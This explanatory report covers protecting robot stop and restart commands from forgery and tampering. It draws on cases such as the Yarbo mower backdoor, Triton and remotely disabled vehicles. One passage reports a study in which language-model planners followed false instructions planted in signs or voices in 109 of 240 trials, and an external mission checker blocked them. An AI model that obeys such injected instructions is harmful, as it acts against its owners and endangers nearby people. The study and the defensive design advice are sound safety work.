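| 16 bits | 11 minutes | 1.3 seconds |
| 32 bits | 497 days | 1 day |
| 64 bits | 5.8 billion years | 11.7 million years |

Increasing the length from 32 to 64 bits adds only four bytes to each message, so there is little reason to use the shorter length on a modern link.

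A longer check value makes guessing harder without blocking genuine commands. Making the robot ignore all commands for a minute after ten wrong guesses would also slow an attacker, but the attacker could then block genuine stops by sending ten invalid commands every minute. The robot can also alert staff when it receives many invalid commands.

### Why restarting should need more proof than stopping

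A worker who sees a truck about to hit someone has no time to enter a password, so the stop buttons on the machine should work for anyone. A saboteur can press one too, but has to be in the building, can stop only one truck at a time and risks being seen. The Go1's radio switch, by contrast, let anyone in range stop the robot, even from behind a wall.

Restarting is different because waiting is usually safe. A mistaken stop in a warehouse costs a few minutes, whereas a mistaken restart can crush someone who has reached under the truck. For the warehouse truck, the rules might look like this:

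| Command | Who may give it | Proof needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop by a button on the truck | Anyone beside it | None |
| Remote stop of one truck | Any operator on duty | Valid check value, expiry within a minute |
| Restart after a remote pause | An operator with restart rights | Signature that includes a fresh random number from the truck, and clear scanners |
| Restart after someone pressed the truck's emergency stop | Staff at the truck, then the operator | Reset by hand after checking the area, then a signed restart command |

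The reset in the last row should make a restart possible without moving the truck, so that the person who resets the button can step clear before the operator sends the restart command. Software cannot replace this local check, because a valid signature shows who sent the command, not whether someone is under the truck.

A poor setting can easily remove this protection. For example, VDA 5050 has an option that lets a remote command end a pause that someone started with a button on the truck. Owners should leave this option off wherever people work near the trucks.

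A stop command should need less proof that it is genuine than a restart command only when stopping leaves the machine in a safe state. For a drone or a walking robot, the command that needs less proof should therefore make the machine land or sit down, and a remote power cut should need proof as strong as a restart does. A walking robot still needs a power cut-off on its body in case its software stops responding.

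### When authentication blocks a genuine stop

The main objection to authenticating stop commands is that the check could delay or prevent a stop in an emergency. Delay is the smaller problem, because computing a short keyed check value usually takes well under a millisecond, even on a modest processor, and a truck moving at 1.5 metres per second travels less than 2 millimetres in a millisecond. Signatures take longer, particularly on small chips. Chepuri and Srivastava note that rare long pauses matter more for a physical robot than a small average delay, so an owner should measure the slowest checks as well as the typical ones.

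Refusing a genuine stop is more dangerous. It can happen because the operator's certificate has expired, the truck's clock is wrong, or a replacement truck has the wrong key. These faults can go unnoticed for months if nobody uses the remote stop.

Whether authentication is still worthwhile depends on how often it blocks genuine stops. Suppose that, without authentication, someone would forge a stop for the whole warehouse once every five years, costing $20,000 each time, or an average of $4,000 a year. As in the earlier example, the owner urgently needs a remote stop once every ten years, and a missed one costs $500,000. If authentication blocks 1% of genuine stops, it costs an average of 0.1 × 0.01 × $500,000, or $500 a year. Authentication remains cheaper than going without it until it blocks 8% of genuine stops. An owner who never tests the remote stop can't know whether the site is below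 that rate.

Several measures make it rare for a robot to refuse a genuine command. Operators can test the remote stop with their real credentials at the start of a shift, so they find an expired certificate before they need the stop. The robot can allow more clock error for a stop than for a restart, because a delayed stop usually does less harm than a delayed restart. A second operator with a separate key can send the command if the first key fails. The buttons on the truck must work without any of this equipment.

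Chepuri and Srivastava propose a broader solution called AuthGuard-R, a program placed between the planning software and the robot's controls. It compares each action with a mission that an authorised person has signed, and a separate safety check decides whether the action is physically safe. The robot moves only if the action passes both checks, because a safe movement can still be unauthorised. In their example, a hospital robot has orders to take medicine to Station 101, but its camera reads a notice redirecting deliveries to Station 103, a change that nobody with authority has approved.

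AuthGuard-R rejects ordinary mission commands whenever it cannot verify them, including when its own checking software has an error. For emergencies, Chepuri and Srivastava suggest a small set of actions that the owner authorises in advance:

- stopping all movement
- releasing dangerous force
- returning to a marked safe position
- asking a person for help

A separate policy sets narrow conditions for each action, so a robot with an expired mission or a failed network can still stop but cannot continue its deliveries. Another requirement is that no command gets through unchecked if the checking program crashes.

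Letting the most urgent actions run without a fresh signature answers the objection well, but it also gives a saboteur a few actions to abuse. If a false alarm is enough to trigger the emergency stop, an attacker can keep the robot idle without any key. The owner has to decide which signals can trigger these actions, such as a button, a trusted sensor or an authenticated operator, and exclude text that the robot happens to read.

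A mistake in one test showed that AuthGuard-R's protection depends heavily on the conditions written into the policy. The robot was meant to return to its base only when a trusted sensor reported a low battery, but the policy left this condition out, so AuthGuard-R accepted a return that it should have refused. After the researchers added the condition, AuthGuard-R rejected the same action.

In the main experiment, Chepuri and Srivastava gave two language models a task together with a false instruction from an untrusted source, such as a sign or a voice. The models did not see the signed mission, which AuthGuard-R used to check the actions they proposed. They followed the false instruction in 109 of 240 trials, with Claude Haiku 4.5 doing so in about 20% of its trials and Qwen2.5 7B in about 72%. AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 unauthorised actions. It also blocked eleven hand-written attacks,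 including a replay and the use of a mission on the wrong robot, and allowed all seven legitimate actions in that test.

The results are good evidence that a simple external check can enforce a mission even when the planning model is easy to fool. They are preliminary, though, because nobody has yet run the system on a robot or in a full simulator. None of the reported attack types targeted the pre-authorised emergency actions, so that part of the design is reasonable but unproven. The tests also included only seven legitimate actions, too few to show how often the system would refuse genuine commands in daily use.

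All these checks assume that the software performing them is intact, which an intruder with root access could change.

### Storing and replacing keys

Giving each robot its own key, which works on no other robot, limits the damage if a key is stolen, but the owner then has hundreds of keys to look after. One solution is to compute each robot's key from a secret master key and the robot's serial number. The management service then stores only the master key, and each robot stores only its own key. If the master key is not secret, each robot's key will be as easy to work out as the Ecovacs root passwords were.

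Anyone who steals the master key can compute every robot's key, so the master key should be stored in a dedicated security device that produces check values without releasing it. A small chip in each robot can protect that robot's own key in the same way. Trend Micro recommends tamper-proof hardware for industrial remotes because its researchers found most of the products they examined easy to open.

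A thief who takes a working remote can press its buttons without extracting its key. The owner must therefore be able to cancel one remote without disabling the others, which is possible only if each remote has its own key. The computer that programs the remotes also needs protection. Andersson and colleagues warn that an intruder who controls it can alter the remotes' firmware and gain lasting access.

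Using different keys for stopping, restarting and updating a robot also helps. Someone who steals only the stop key can cause expensive interruptions, but cannot restart the robot or install new software.

Owners have to replace keys after a theft, when staff with access leave, and from time to time as a precaution. Replacement is risky because a mistake can leave a robot unable to recognise its operator. A careful replacement has four steps:

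1. The owner sends the new key under the protection of a separate key that serves only for replacements. If the old command key protected it, someone who had stolen that key could read the new one as well.
2. The robot answers a test message to prove that it has stored the new key correctly.
3. The robot accepts both keys for a short time, so that a console still using the old one can stop it.
4. The robot deletes the old key. Any truck that was away for repair gets its new key by cable before it returns to work.

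After a theft, the owner should skip the third step, even though some trucks may then ignore remote commands until staff reach them. For routine changes, updating five trucks at a time limits an error to five remote stops instead of fifty. Certificates should expire on different dates, so that one forgotten renewal does not cut off the whole fleet.

Pairing a new remote with a machine needs similar care. Andersson and colleagues' re-pairing attack shows that an intruder may not need an existing key if the machine readily accepts a new one. Requiring someone to press a button inside a locked cover on the truck prevents a stranger from pairing a remote by radio alone.

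### The NSA's warning and robots with long service lives

A robot can remain in use after its signature method stops being secure. Large quantum computers could break the signature methods that most devices use today, although nobody has yet built one powerful enough. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers.

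The NSA expressed particular concern about firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust. A hardware root of trust is the factory-set part that a device relies on to decide whether its software is genuine. Its cryptographic method can be difficult or impossible to change later. The NSA said that buying devices without post-quantum protection "could create persistent vulnerabilities and require costly hardware replacement" (quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research*, 2026).

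Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA and two other US government bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography now in use, so the advice does not mean that attackers can forge signed robot commands today. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* says the advice covers systems for intelligence, military command, weapons and similar purposes, so it does not bind ordinary warehouse owners. A military robot could be part of such a system, and new purchases for these systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027.

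The dates still matter to other buyers, because a truck bought in 2027 and kept for 15 years will run until 2042. Otto reports that the US government wants its own agencies to finish the move to post-quantum cryptography by 2030, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* gives 2035 as the British target for large organisations.

The firmware signature is the most urgent part for a robot. Someone who could forge it in 2038 could install altered software on every truck that still relied on it, and the maker might not be able to fix this with an update. Buyers should ask which signature method the robot's start-up check uses and whether the maker can replace it. gHale (2026), in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, adds that devices need enough memory and processing power for future methods.

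Short commands are easier to protect. MTSI's *The Current State of Encryption Capabilities 2026* (2026) explains that shared-key methods such as AES-256 resist quantum attacks much better than today's public-key methods, because a quantum computer would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps to find the key. A check value computed with a 256-bit secret key has a similar advantage.

A keyed check value is also much smaller than a post-quantum signature. A 64-bit check value takes up 8 bytes, while a signature from ML-DSA-87, the general-purpose signature method in the NSA's recommended suite, takes up 4,627 bytes. A signature from the common Ed25519 method takes up 64 bytes. On a stop channel that carries 10,000 bits a second, sending the ML-DSA-87 signature takes 3.7 seconds, during which the warehouse truck travels 5.6 metres. Sending the check value takes about 6 milliseconds. Keyed check values are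 therefore better for stops on such a channel, while updates and restarts can wait for a longer signature.

The NSA also warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read it later. A recorded stop command is useless once it expires, but a recorded message containing a robot's long-term key could be valuable for as long as the robot uses that key. Owners can load such keys by cable, or replace them after upgrading the link.

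Post-quantum methods may need replacing too. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-DSA and a related encryption standard. Outside experts judged that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard, MeriTalk reports, and the NSA continues to recommend both. In March, before the disclosure, Stern (2026) expected no major changes to the NSA's list during the transition. For firmware, the list also includes LMS and XMSS, which rely on different mathematics, so they are a sensible choice for a start-up check that nobody can change later.

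Older robots may have no upgrade available. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA recommends isolating and monitoring government systems that their operators cannot fix at once. The same advice suits an old warehouse truck until it is replaced. But a robot that accepts commands without any authentication, as the Vision 60 did, has a more urgent problem than quantum computers. Even an ordinary signature or check value would make it much more secure.

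## Protecting the stop function from tampering

An intruder with root access can alter the software that checks stop and restart commands, so they don't need to forge one. The stop function therefore also needs protection from the robot's own main computer. A robot lawnmower that made headlines in May 2026 seems to have lacked this protection.

### The Yarbo lawnmower

Yarbo sells a yard robot on tank treads that can mow grass or clear snow, depending on the attachment. It costs about $5,000 and weighs about 90 kg. Andreas Makris, one of the two researchers behind UniPwn, found that he could take control of these robots over the internet. *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower* (Hollister, 2026), an article on the technology site The Verge, reports that Makris was tracking more than 11,000 of them worldwide. *Yarbo's robot mower* (2026), by the security firm Kaspersky, gives a figure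 of 6,000 and does not explain the difference.

All the robots had the same root password, written into their firmware. An owner could set a better one, but the next update changed it back. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7414* (2026) rates this flaw 9.8 out of 10.

The password was so dangerous because Yarbo had also built in remote access for diagnosing faults. Each robot kept a connection open to the company's servers, and anyone with the password and a robot's serial number could log in through it. Owners had no setting to turn this off. According to *CVE-2026-7413* (2026), a disclosure that the hackers' group AHA! published with Makris, the robot restored the access when it started up, and a factory reset did not remove it.

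Yarbo's cloud service had similar faults. CISA's *ICSA-26-162-01* (June 2026) explains that the phone app contained one broker login for all users, and that the cloud did not check which robots a login was allowed to command. As with the Shark vacuums, an ordinary customer's login would have worked on other people's machines. CISA knew of no attacks using these flaws.

To demonstrate the danger, Makris used his computer in Germany to drive a mower in the United States while Hollister lay in its path. The mower, driving in reverse with its blades off, climbed onto Hollister's chest before Makris moved it off. Nothing on the mower prevented the collision. Kaspersky concludes that it has no hard-wired protection against hitting obstacles, but one test in reverse cannot prove that.

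Makris says that after someone presses the mower's red emergency stop button, an attacker can send a command that releases it. Neither Hollister nor Kaspersky describes a test of this, so the only evidence is Makris's word. If he is right, an attacker could release the button while the person who pressed it is reaching under the mower to clear a jam.

### What Yarbo changed

Makris first wrote to Yarbo on 12 April. The company had no contact for security reports, and it assured him that his robot was "completely secure and under your exclusive control". He published his findings on 7 May without waiting for a fix, which researchers seldom do. He considered the remote access a deliberate design choice and doubted the company would change it without public pressure.

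The next day Yarbo (2026) accepted that his core findings were accurate and apologised for its first response. It had temporarily disabled the remote access and reset the root passwords. But *Here is Yarbo’s promise to fix the robot mower* (Hollister, 2026) pointed out that the company still planned to keep remote access for its own staff, with the owner's permission. Yarbo argued that removing it would make it harder to help customers with safety and connection problems. Three days later the company dropped this plan. Co-founder Kenneth Kohlmann said in *Yarbo says it will remove the intentional backdoor* (Hollister, 2026) that owners would get remote access only if they asked for it, through a temporary connection that works once.

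In its first progress report, Yarbo (2026) said it had withdrawn the old shared passwords. In its second, it said that each robot now identifies itself with its own certificate, and that users can command only robots they own or have permission to use. These changes address the faults that exposed the whole fleet at once. In July, however, Kaspersky said it was still unclear whether Yarbo had fixed everything. Hollister noted that outsiders would find this harder to check because the company was locking down the robots, though Makris might be able to check it.

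None of the three statements mentions the emergency stop. The repairs make the command that releases the button harder to reach, but they may not have removed the command. If it still exists, anyone who finds another way to gain root access can use it.

### A stop that the main computer cannot undo

The solution is to give the stop its own way of cutting the power and to make sure that only someone at the machine can release it. On the warehouse truck, this could work as follows:

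1. A worker presses the button, which opens two separate contacts and then stays down by itself.
2. The safety controller sees that a contact has opened. It lets the truck brake for a fixed time, then switches off two relays that feed the drive motors. The relays are in series, so either one is enough to cut the power.
3. The controller checks that both relays have opened. If one has stuck, it refuses any restart.
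4. To release the stop, someone has to twist the button back out and press a reset switch on the truck.
5. Only then can the operator's restart command have any effect.

The main computer can request a stop from the safety controller and read its status, but no wire or message lets it request a release. After a stop, an intruder with root access to the main computer can still command the wheels to turn, but the motors will have no power.

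The power cut has to cover every dangerous part, which on a mower includes the blades as well as the treads. The laser scanners should connect directly to the safety controller, because an intruder could otherwise drive the robot into someone before anybody reaches the stop button. A radio receiver for remote stops should connect there too, so that the owner can still stop a truck when an intruder controls its main computer.

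Releasing every stop by hand is slow. If a saboteur triggers the emergency stop on 500 robots and each takes ten minutes to inspect and reset, staff need about 83 working hours to get them all moving. Delivery robots spread across a city take much longer because staff have to travel to them. Owners can limit the problem by keeping the emergency stop for danger and using an ordinary pause, which they can lift remotely, for everyday interruptions. An intruder on the main computer could also lift the pause, so nobody should work on a robot that is only paused.

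A safety controller needs extra software to sit a humanoid down or land a drone, and that software gives an attacker more code to target.

### Comparing three kinds of stop

Designers can build the stop function with wires and relays, with a certified safety controller, or as a program on the main computer. The costs below are rough estimates for a machine the size of the warehouse truck.

| | Hard-wired stop | Certified safety controller | Software stop |
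|---|---|---|---|
| Parts per robot | Up to a few hundred dollars | Several hundred to a few thousand dollars | Almost nothing |
| What it can do | Cut the power, at once or after a fixed delay | Brake in a set order, limit speed, change scanner zones | Anything the robot can do, such as clearing a doorway first |
| How to change it | Rewire it | Reprogram it with the maker's tool and repeat the safety checks | Install an update |
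| Who can tamper with it | Someone at the machine | Someone at the machine, or anyone who can reach its programming connection | Anyone with root access |

A software stop is the most flexible kind and works well for daily use. It should never be the only stop on a machine that can injure someone, because it fails when an intruder controls the robot.

Suppose a separate safety controller adds $800 to the price of each of 50 trucks that run for ten years, or $4,000 a year for the fleet. At $500,000 per missed stop, as in the earlier examples, the controllers pay for themselves if they lower the fleet's yearly chance of a missed stop by 0.8 percentage points. Most industrial trucks need such a controller anyway to protect people from accidents, so the owner only has to make sure that the stop cannot be released over the network. Separate hardware is harder to justify for a small robot vacuum,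 which can hardly injure anyone.

### Keeping altered software off the main computer

A separate stop limits what an intruder can do but does not keep them out of the main computer, where they could still film the building or disrupt deliveries. Secure boot makes it harder for them to stay there, because it checks at start-up that the robot's software was signed by an approved party. A chip in the robot contains the maker's public key, or a fingerprint of it, which nobody can change. At start-up, the chip uses that key to check the first small program, which checks the operating system, which in turn checks the robot's applications. The robot does not start any program that fails its check.

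Secure boot does not block bad software that the maker signed. Yarbo's shared password and remote access were part of the official firmware, so both would have passed the check. Secure boot also does not stop an intruder who breaks in after start-up through a flaw in genuine software, although restarting the robot should remove a program that exists only in memory. The check often excludes settings, maps and scanner zones, because owners need to change them.

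With signed updates, the robot checks the maker's signature before installing new software, so an intruder on the network cannot install a forged version. The protection fails if someone steals the signing key or gets into the maker's systems before the software is signed. The second happened to the American software company SolarWinds in 2020, when intruders added hidden code to a network management product and the company signed it and sent it to thousands of customers. A maker can reduce the risk by keeping the key in a dedicated security device and requiring two people to approve each release.

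An old version with a known flaw still carries a valid signature, so an attacker may try to reinstall it. To prevent this, the robot stores the lowest version number it will accept in memory whose value can only increase. If that number is 12, the robot rejects version 11 even though the maker signed it. BlackLotus, malware that the security firm ESET analysed in 2023, got past secure boot on Windows computers by installing its own copy of an older, signed start-up program. Microsoft had fixed the program's flaw but had not yet blocked the old version.

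If a new version is faulty, this protection prevents the owner from returning to the old one. The maker should therefore raise the minimum version number only after the new version has worked well on some of the robots. If a problem appears later, the maker can sign the old code again under a higher number, as long as that code has no dangerous flaw. A robot that never receives updates gets no benefit from this protection, because its minimum never rises.

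Remote attestation lets the owner check from elsewhere which software a robot is running. During start-up, the robot computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of a program changes. A security chip combines these fingerprints one after another:

new record = hash(old record + fingerprint of the next program)

The chip adds entries to the record but never lets software overwrite them, so a program that starts later cannot erase an earlier one. The fleet management service sends the robot a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number and the record with a key that never leaves the chip. The service then compares the record with a list of approved versions and can refuse to give orders to a robot whose record does not match.

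Basic attestation records only what the robot loaded at start-up, so it does not detect an intruder who later breaks in through a flaw. A matching record shows that the software is the expected version, but that version may still have flaws. If someone forgets to add a new version to the approved list, or deliberately removes the current one, the service may withhold orders from every healthy truck. A mismatch alone should therefore only keep a truck from getting new orders, and stopping it on the road should require a second sign of trouble.

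### Triton and attacks on safety controllers

Safety controllers can themselves be targets. In 2017 attackers used malware that became known as Triton to reach the safety controllers of an oil refinery and petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers, Triconex models from the French company Schneider Electric, were designed to shut the plant down if conditions such as pressure or temperature became dangerous.

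The attackers moved from the company's network to an engineering workstation, the computer staff used to program the safety controllers. The malware was disguised as one of Schneider Electric's own tools and wrote new code into the controllers' memory. Each controller had a physical key switch that should have prevented changes during normal operation, but someone had left it in the programming position.

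The plant stopped because the attackers made a mistake. Each controller has three processors that run the same program and compare their results. According to the security firm FireEye, which investigated, a check between the processors failed, and the controllers shut the plant down as designed. A US indictment made public in 2022 describes two emergency shutdowns. Julian Gutmanis, who helped with the investigation, said staff mistook the first, in June, for a technical fault. The attackers still had access in August, when the second shutdown led to their discovery.

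Nobody was injured, and accounts of what the attackers planned to do next rest partly on inference. US prosecutors say the attackers designed the malware to keep the safety systems from working. With those systems disabled, the plant would have run normally until something went wrong, and they would not have shut it down.

Afterwards, Schneider Electric prepared firmware fixes and a tool to detect the malware. It told customers to keep the safety controllers on a separate network and in locked cabinets, and to turn the key to the programming position only while changing the program. The plant's owner has said little publicly about what it changed.

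For robots, the most useful precaution is to make the safety controller impossible to reprogram over the network. Trucks like Omron's come with their safety programs installed, so owners should rarely need to change them. A switch behind a locked cover can enable any necessary changes, and the truck should not be able to drive while the switch is on. A laptop used for programming should be used for nothing else. The owner can also keep a fingerprint of the approved safety program on paper and check the truck's program against it at each service.

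The check that exposed Triton stops the machine whenever the controller's processors disagree. This protects people, but it also lets an attacker who can do no more than corrupt the controller halt production. For a factory or warehouse that is the right choice, since a stopped truck is far less dangerous than one with a disabled safety controller.

### Recovering after a takeover

After a takeover, owners naturally want to get the robots working again quickly. Restarting too soon can let the intruder straight back in, as the refinery's first shutdown showed. A careful recovery proceeds in this order:

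1. **Isolate the robots.** Staff stop them with the buttons on the machines, then disconnect them from the network. They should not rely on a remote command, because the intruder may control the software that receives it. Before wiping anything, they copy the logs and, where possible, the memory of at least one affected robot, since both may reveal how the intruder got in.
2. **Cancel the old keys.** The owner blocks every password, certificate and key that the robots, consoles and fleet management service used. The new keys must wait until the robots have clean software. An intruder who still has root access could read them as soon as they arrived.
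3. **Reinstall trusted software.** The fleet management service comes first, because it could infect every robot again. Staff then load each robot by cable from a copy that has been offline since before the attack, and install the fix for the flaw that the intruder used. Only then do they load the new keys.
4. **Inspect the machine.** They compare the safety controller's program with the approved fingerprint, check the scanner zones, speed limits and maps, and look for added hardware. They also press the emergency stop and make sure that nothing sent over the network releases it.
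5. **Restart in small groups.** The first few robots run in a closed area while staff watch their movements and network traffic.

Yarbo could not recall thousands of mowers, so it sent the new passwords and software over the internet. The update locks out anyone who knew only the old password. It might not remove an attacker who had already installed their own program, because someone with root access can make a robot report a successful update without installing it. Secure boot and attestation make a remote repair much more trustworthy, which is a good reason to have them in place before an attack.

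At half an hour per truck, one technician needs 25 hours to reinstall the software by cable on a fleet of 50. An owner who cannot wait that long can have several cables and tested copies of the software ready, or keep a few spare trucks switched off and disconnected to take over the most urgent work.

Even if the first group of restarted trucks shows no problems, the intruder's software may still be in the fleet. If 5 of the 50 trucks are infected and the owner restarts 5 trucks chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them is infected is only 42%. With 10 trucks, it rises to 69%. Hidden software may also wait for days before it does anything. The owner should therefore choose the first group from the trucks that the intruder is known to have used, leave time between groups, and keep watching the network traffic after the last truck is back at work.

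## Deciding who may disable a robot

The protections described so far keep out people who have no right to command a robot. They do little against misuse by an employee with a valid login or by the company that supplied the robot, because their commands are genuine and the robot accepts them. The owner therefore has to decide who may disable a robot, how many robots one person can disable, and when someone else has to approve the command.

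### The disabled cars in Austin

In February 2010 more than 100 drivers in Austin, Texas, found that their cars would not start or that the horns would not stop. The dealership that sold the cars, Texas Auto Center, had fitted them with remote immobilisers. According to The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010), the dealership used the immobilisers on customers who fell behind with their payments, instead of repossessing their cars.

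*Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet* (Carlton, 2010) reported that police had arrested Omar Ramos-Lopez, a 20-year-old former employee, and charged him with felony breach of computer security. The details come from the police and the dealership at the time of the arrest, so they are allegations, not court findings.

The dealership had closed Ramos-Lopez's account when it laid him off, but he allegedly logged in with a colleague's password. According to a Wired report quoted in Schneier's *Disabling Cars by Remote Control*, the intruder first searched for particular customers by name, then found a list of all 1,100 customers whose cars had the device and started working through it in alphabetical order.

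One password gave access to every car, and nobody else had to approve the commands. The dealership was also slow to recognise the attack. Its manager said staff "initially dismissed it as mechanical failure", although up to 100 customers were complaining at once, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Disgruntled hacker remotely disables 100 cars*. The attack ended only when the dealership reset its passwords. By then, customers had missed work and paid for tow trucks.

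### The farm machines taken from Melitopol

In spring 2022 Russian troops occupying the Ukrainian city of Melitopol emptied a dealership that sold tractors and harvesters made by the American company John Deere. Fylyppov and Lister, in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, reported for CNN that the thieves moved machines more than 700 miles to Chechnya but could not use them because someone had locked them remotely, according to a Ukrainian businessman in the area. The German broadcaster DW reported that the Swedish maker Väderstad also said stolen machines had been locked, which adds some support.

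It is less clear who sent the command. The Washington Times (2022) says the dealership did, while The Drive (2022) notes that the reports do not name anyone. The case is therefore good evidence that someone on the supplier's side disabled machines on purpose, but it does not establish that John Deere itself did.

Few people outside Russia would object to this use. But the lock works whether or not the person in the cab is a thief, so the same command could stop the tractor of a farmer who had paid for it.

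### The Yutong buses in Oslo

Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, has about 300 electric buses from the Chinese maker Yutong. In 2025 it tested a new Yutong bus and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL inside a mountain, cut off from outside signals. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the cameras were not connected to the internet, so nobody could spy through them remotely.

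The test found that Yutong can access each bus over the mobile network for updates and diagnostics, according to *Comprehensive safety testing for cyber risks of electric buses in Oslo* (2025), a version of Ruter's statement from EMTA, an association of transport authorities. This access includes the system that manages the battery and power supply, so Yutong could in theory stop a bus or make it unusable.

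ScandAsia reports that Ruter found no evidence that anyone had misused this access. Ruter's published findings do not describe a test in which anyone stopped a bus. The comparison is also weak evidence about Chinese buses in particular, because the VDL bus could not receive updates over the air. Nahverkehrspraxis' *Norway stages European ‘Cyberbus-Gate’*, an opinionated article in the German trade press, reasonably asks why Ruter did not test a modern European bus with similar online functions. Ruter has stressed that its findings apply to connected vehicles in general.

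Yutong replied that it installs updates only with the customer's consent and that no outside signal can affect the accelerator, steering or brakes. This does not fully answer Ruter, because a bus that loses power will stop regardless of its pedals. According to The Straits Times' *China's bus giant Yutong wants to win the world over*, the company also says a remote shutdown is technically impossible.

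British investigators agreed with Ruter on this point. According to El HuffPost's *Alarma en Reino Unido*, they looked into about 700 Yutong buses in the UK and concluded that a remote shutdown was "technically possible", though they had no evidence that one had happened. The government does not plan to ban the buses, according to DonanımHaber's *İngiltere’de Çinli elektrikli otobüs krizi*.

In September 2026 an audit for the Danish transport agency Movia gave Yutong top marks on several measures, including compliance with United Nations standards for cybersecurity and software updates. These marks are evidence of good procedures, but whoever runs an update system may still be able to use it to stop a bus, even if the system is well run.

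Ruter's chief executive said the results were not as bad as he had feared. The bus's critical systems have only one connection to the outside world, so Ruter can easily isolate the bus. Ruter is developing firewalls and a way to delay incoming signals so that its staff can inspect an update before it reaches the bus.

### The case for and against supplier access

The clearest reason to let a supplier disable machines is theft. General Motors can keep a stolen car from restarting, or slow it to idle speed while the brakes and steering still work, according to OKDiario's *Norway tested a Chinese-built bus inside a mountain*. Remote disabling also helps with recalls. If a maker discovers that a battery can catch fire, it can stop every affected robot the same day, while a letter may take weeks to reach all the owners.

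Suppliers can also fix flaws faster when they have access. SharkNinja fixed the flaw in its cloud service for every vacuum at once, whereas a factory with a vulnerable robot arm has to install the update itself.

The main argument against letting a supplier disable robots remotely is that it may not be free to decide how it uses its access. A government can order a company on its territory to disable machines abroad, and criminals can bribe or threaten an employee to do so. Even an owner who trusts the supplier's managers is exposed to anyone who can put pressure on them or their staff.

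Access also gives the supplier power over its customers. A company that can switch a robot off can insist that the owner use its repair service, or raise the price of a subscription once replacing the fleet would cost too much. The US armed forces have a related problem with equipment they are not allowed to repair themselves. Both the House and Senate versions of the yearly defence bill include "right to repair" provisions, but Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, doubts the final text will include major reforms.

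Most of the benefits of remote access come from sending updates and stopping individual machines. An owner can usually allow these uses while refusing to let anyone stop many machines without asking first, which is the source of most of the danger.

### Letting suppliers in on the owner's terms

One compromise is for the owner to open the supplier's access only when it is needed and for a limited time. Yarbo promised this for its mowers after the public learned that the company had permanent remote access to them. If a supplier needs four two-hour sessions a year, the connection is open for 8 hours instead of 8,760, so someone who steals the supplier's credentials has about a thousandth of the time to use them. But the owner needs someone on call to open a session for urgent repairs at night.

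A local override lets the owner cut off the supplier's remote access. Yutong says customers can remove the SIM card or switch off the connected device, and that the bus will still drive normally. But a thief can do the same, so a theft lock that works only over the remote connection is easy to defeat. Requiring the machine to have a recently issued permission to run solves this, but makes the owner dependent on whoever issues the permissions. It is usually best for a company with its own fleet management service to issue them itself.

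The owner also needs a log that the supplier cannot edit unnoticed. One way is to compute each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint, as a security chip does with the programs it records at start-up. The owner keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint on a separate server. If the supplier deletes or changes an entry, recomputing the chain gives a different result. This does not reveal events that the supplier's software never logged, so a device outside the supplier's control, such as a firewall like Ruter's, should also record the traffic.

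A supplier that can install new software without the owner's consent could remove all of these measures with an update. The robot should therefore require two signatures on each update, one from the maker and one from the owner. Few owners can inspect the code in detail, but they can test an update on one robot for a week before signing it for the rest.

### US restrictions on foreign-made robots

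The US government has concentrated on where robots are made. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises radio equipment, added foreign-produced mobile robots to its Covered List of equipment that it considers a security risk. The FCC (2026) notice quotes a finding by security agencies that hostile actors could use data the robots collect to "remotely commandeer" them. The FCC also listed power inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, on the grounds that foreign firms might turn them off.

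New models of foreign-made mobile robots now generally cannot get the authorisation they need for sale in the United States. According to an FCC (2026) fact sheet, people can keep the robots they own, shops can keep selling previously approved models, and the restriction does not affect federal purchases. *US bans Chinese and foreign-made humanoid robots* (Ford, 2026) adds that stationary industrial robots are exempt. *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the FCC will allow security updates for previously authorised devices until 2029.

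The rule covers every foreign country, although the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* describes it as widely understood to target China. Makers can apply to the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, for an exemption, but they must submit a plan for moving production to the United States. The first exemptions went in September to the Swedish mower maker Husqvarna and the Indian warehouse robot maker ANSCER Robotics, according to Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers*.

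Other measures have not got as far:

- **The defence bill.** Section 163 of the House version would bar the Pentagon from buying, leasing or operating humanoid robots linked to countries such as China, Russia and Iran, as Chen (2026), in *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*, reports. The House has passed it. The Senate's own version stalled in July, but Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in early December that a joint text was expected within days. It is unclear whether Section 163 will be in it.
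- **The American Security Robotics Act.** This bill would stop the whole federal government from buying or operating ground robots made by foreign adversaries. Senator Tom Cotton's office's *Cotton, Schumer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Americans’ Data from Foreign Adversaries* (2026) announced its introduction on 26 March, and there is no public sign of a vote since.
- **The GUARD Act.** According to The Ripon Advance's *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports*, it would have security agencies review humanoids and robot dogs from adversary countries for the Covered List. The FCC's July decision has already achieved much of this.
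- **Tariffs.** A presidential proclamation of 28 October orders trade talks on robots and says that tariffs may follow, Steptoe's *Robotics Proclamation Adds Urgency To FCC Conditional Approval Planning* (2026) reports.

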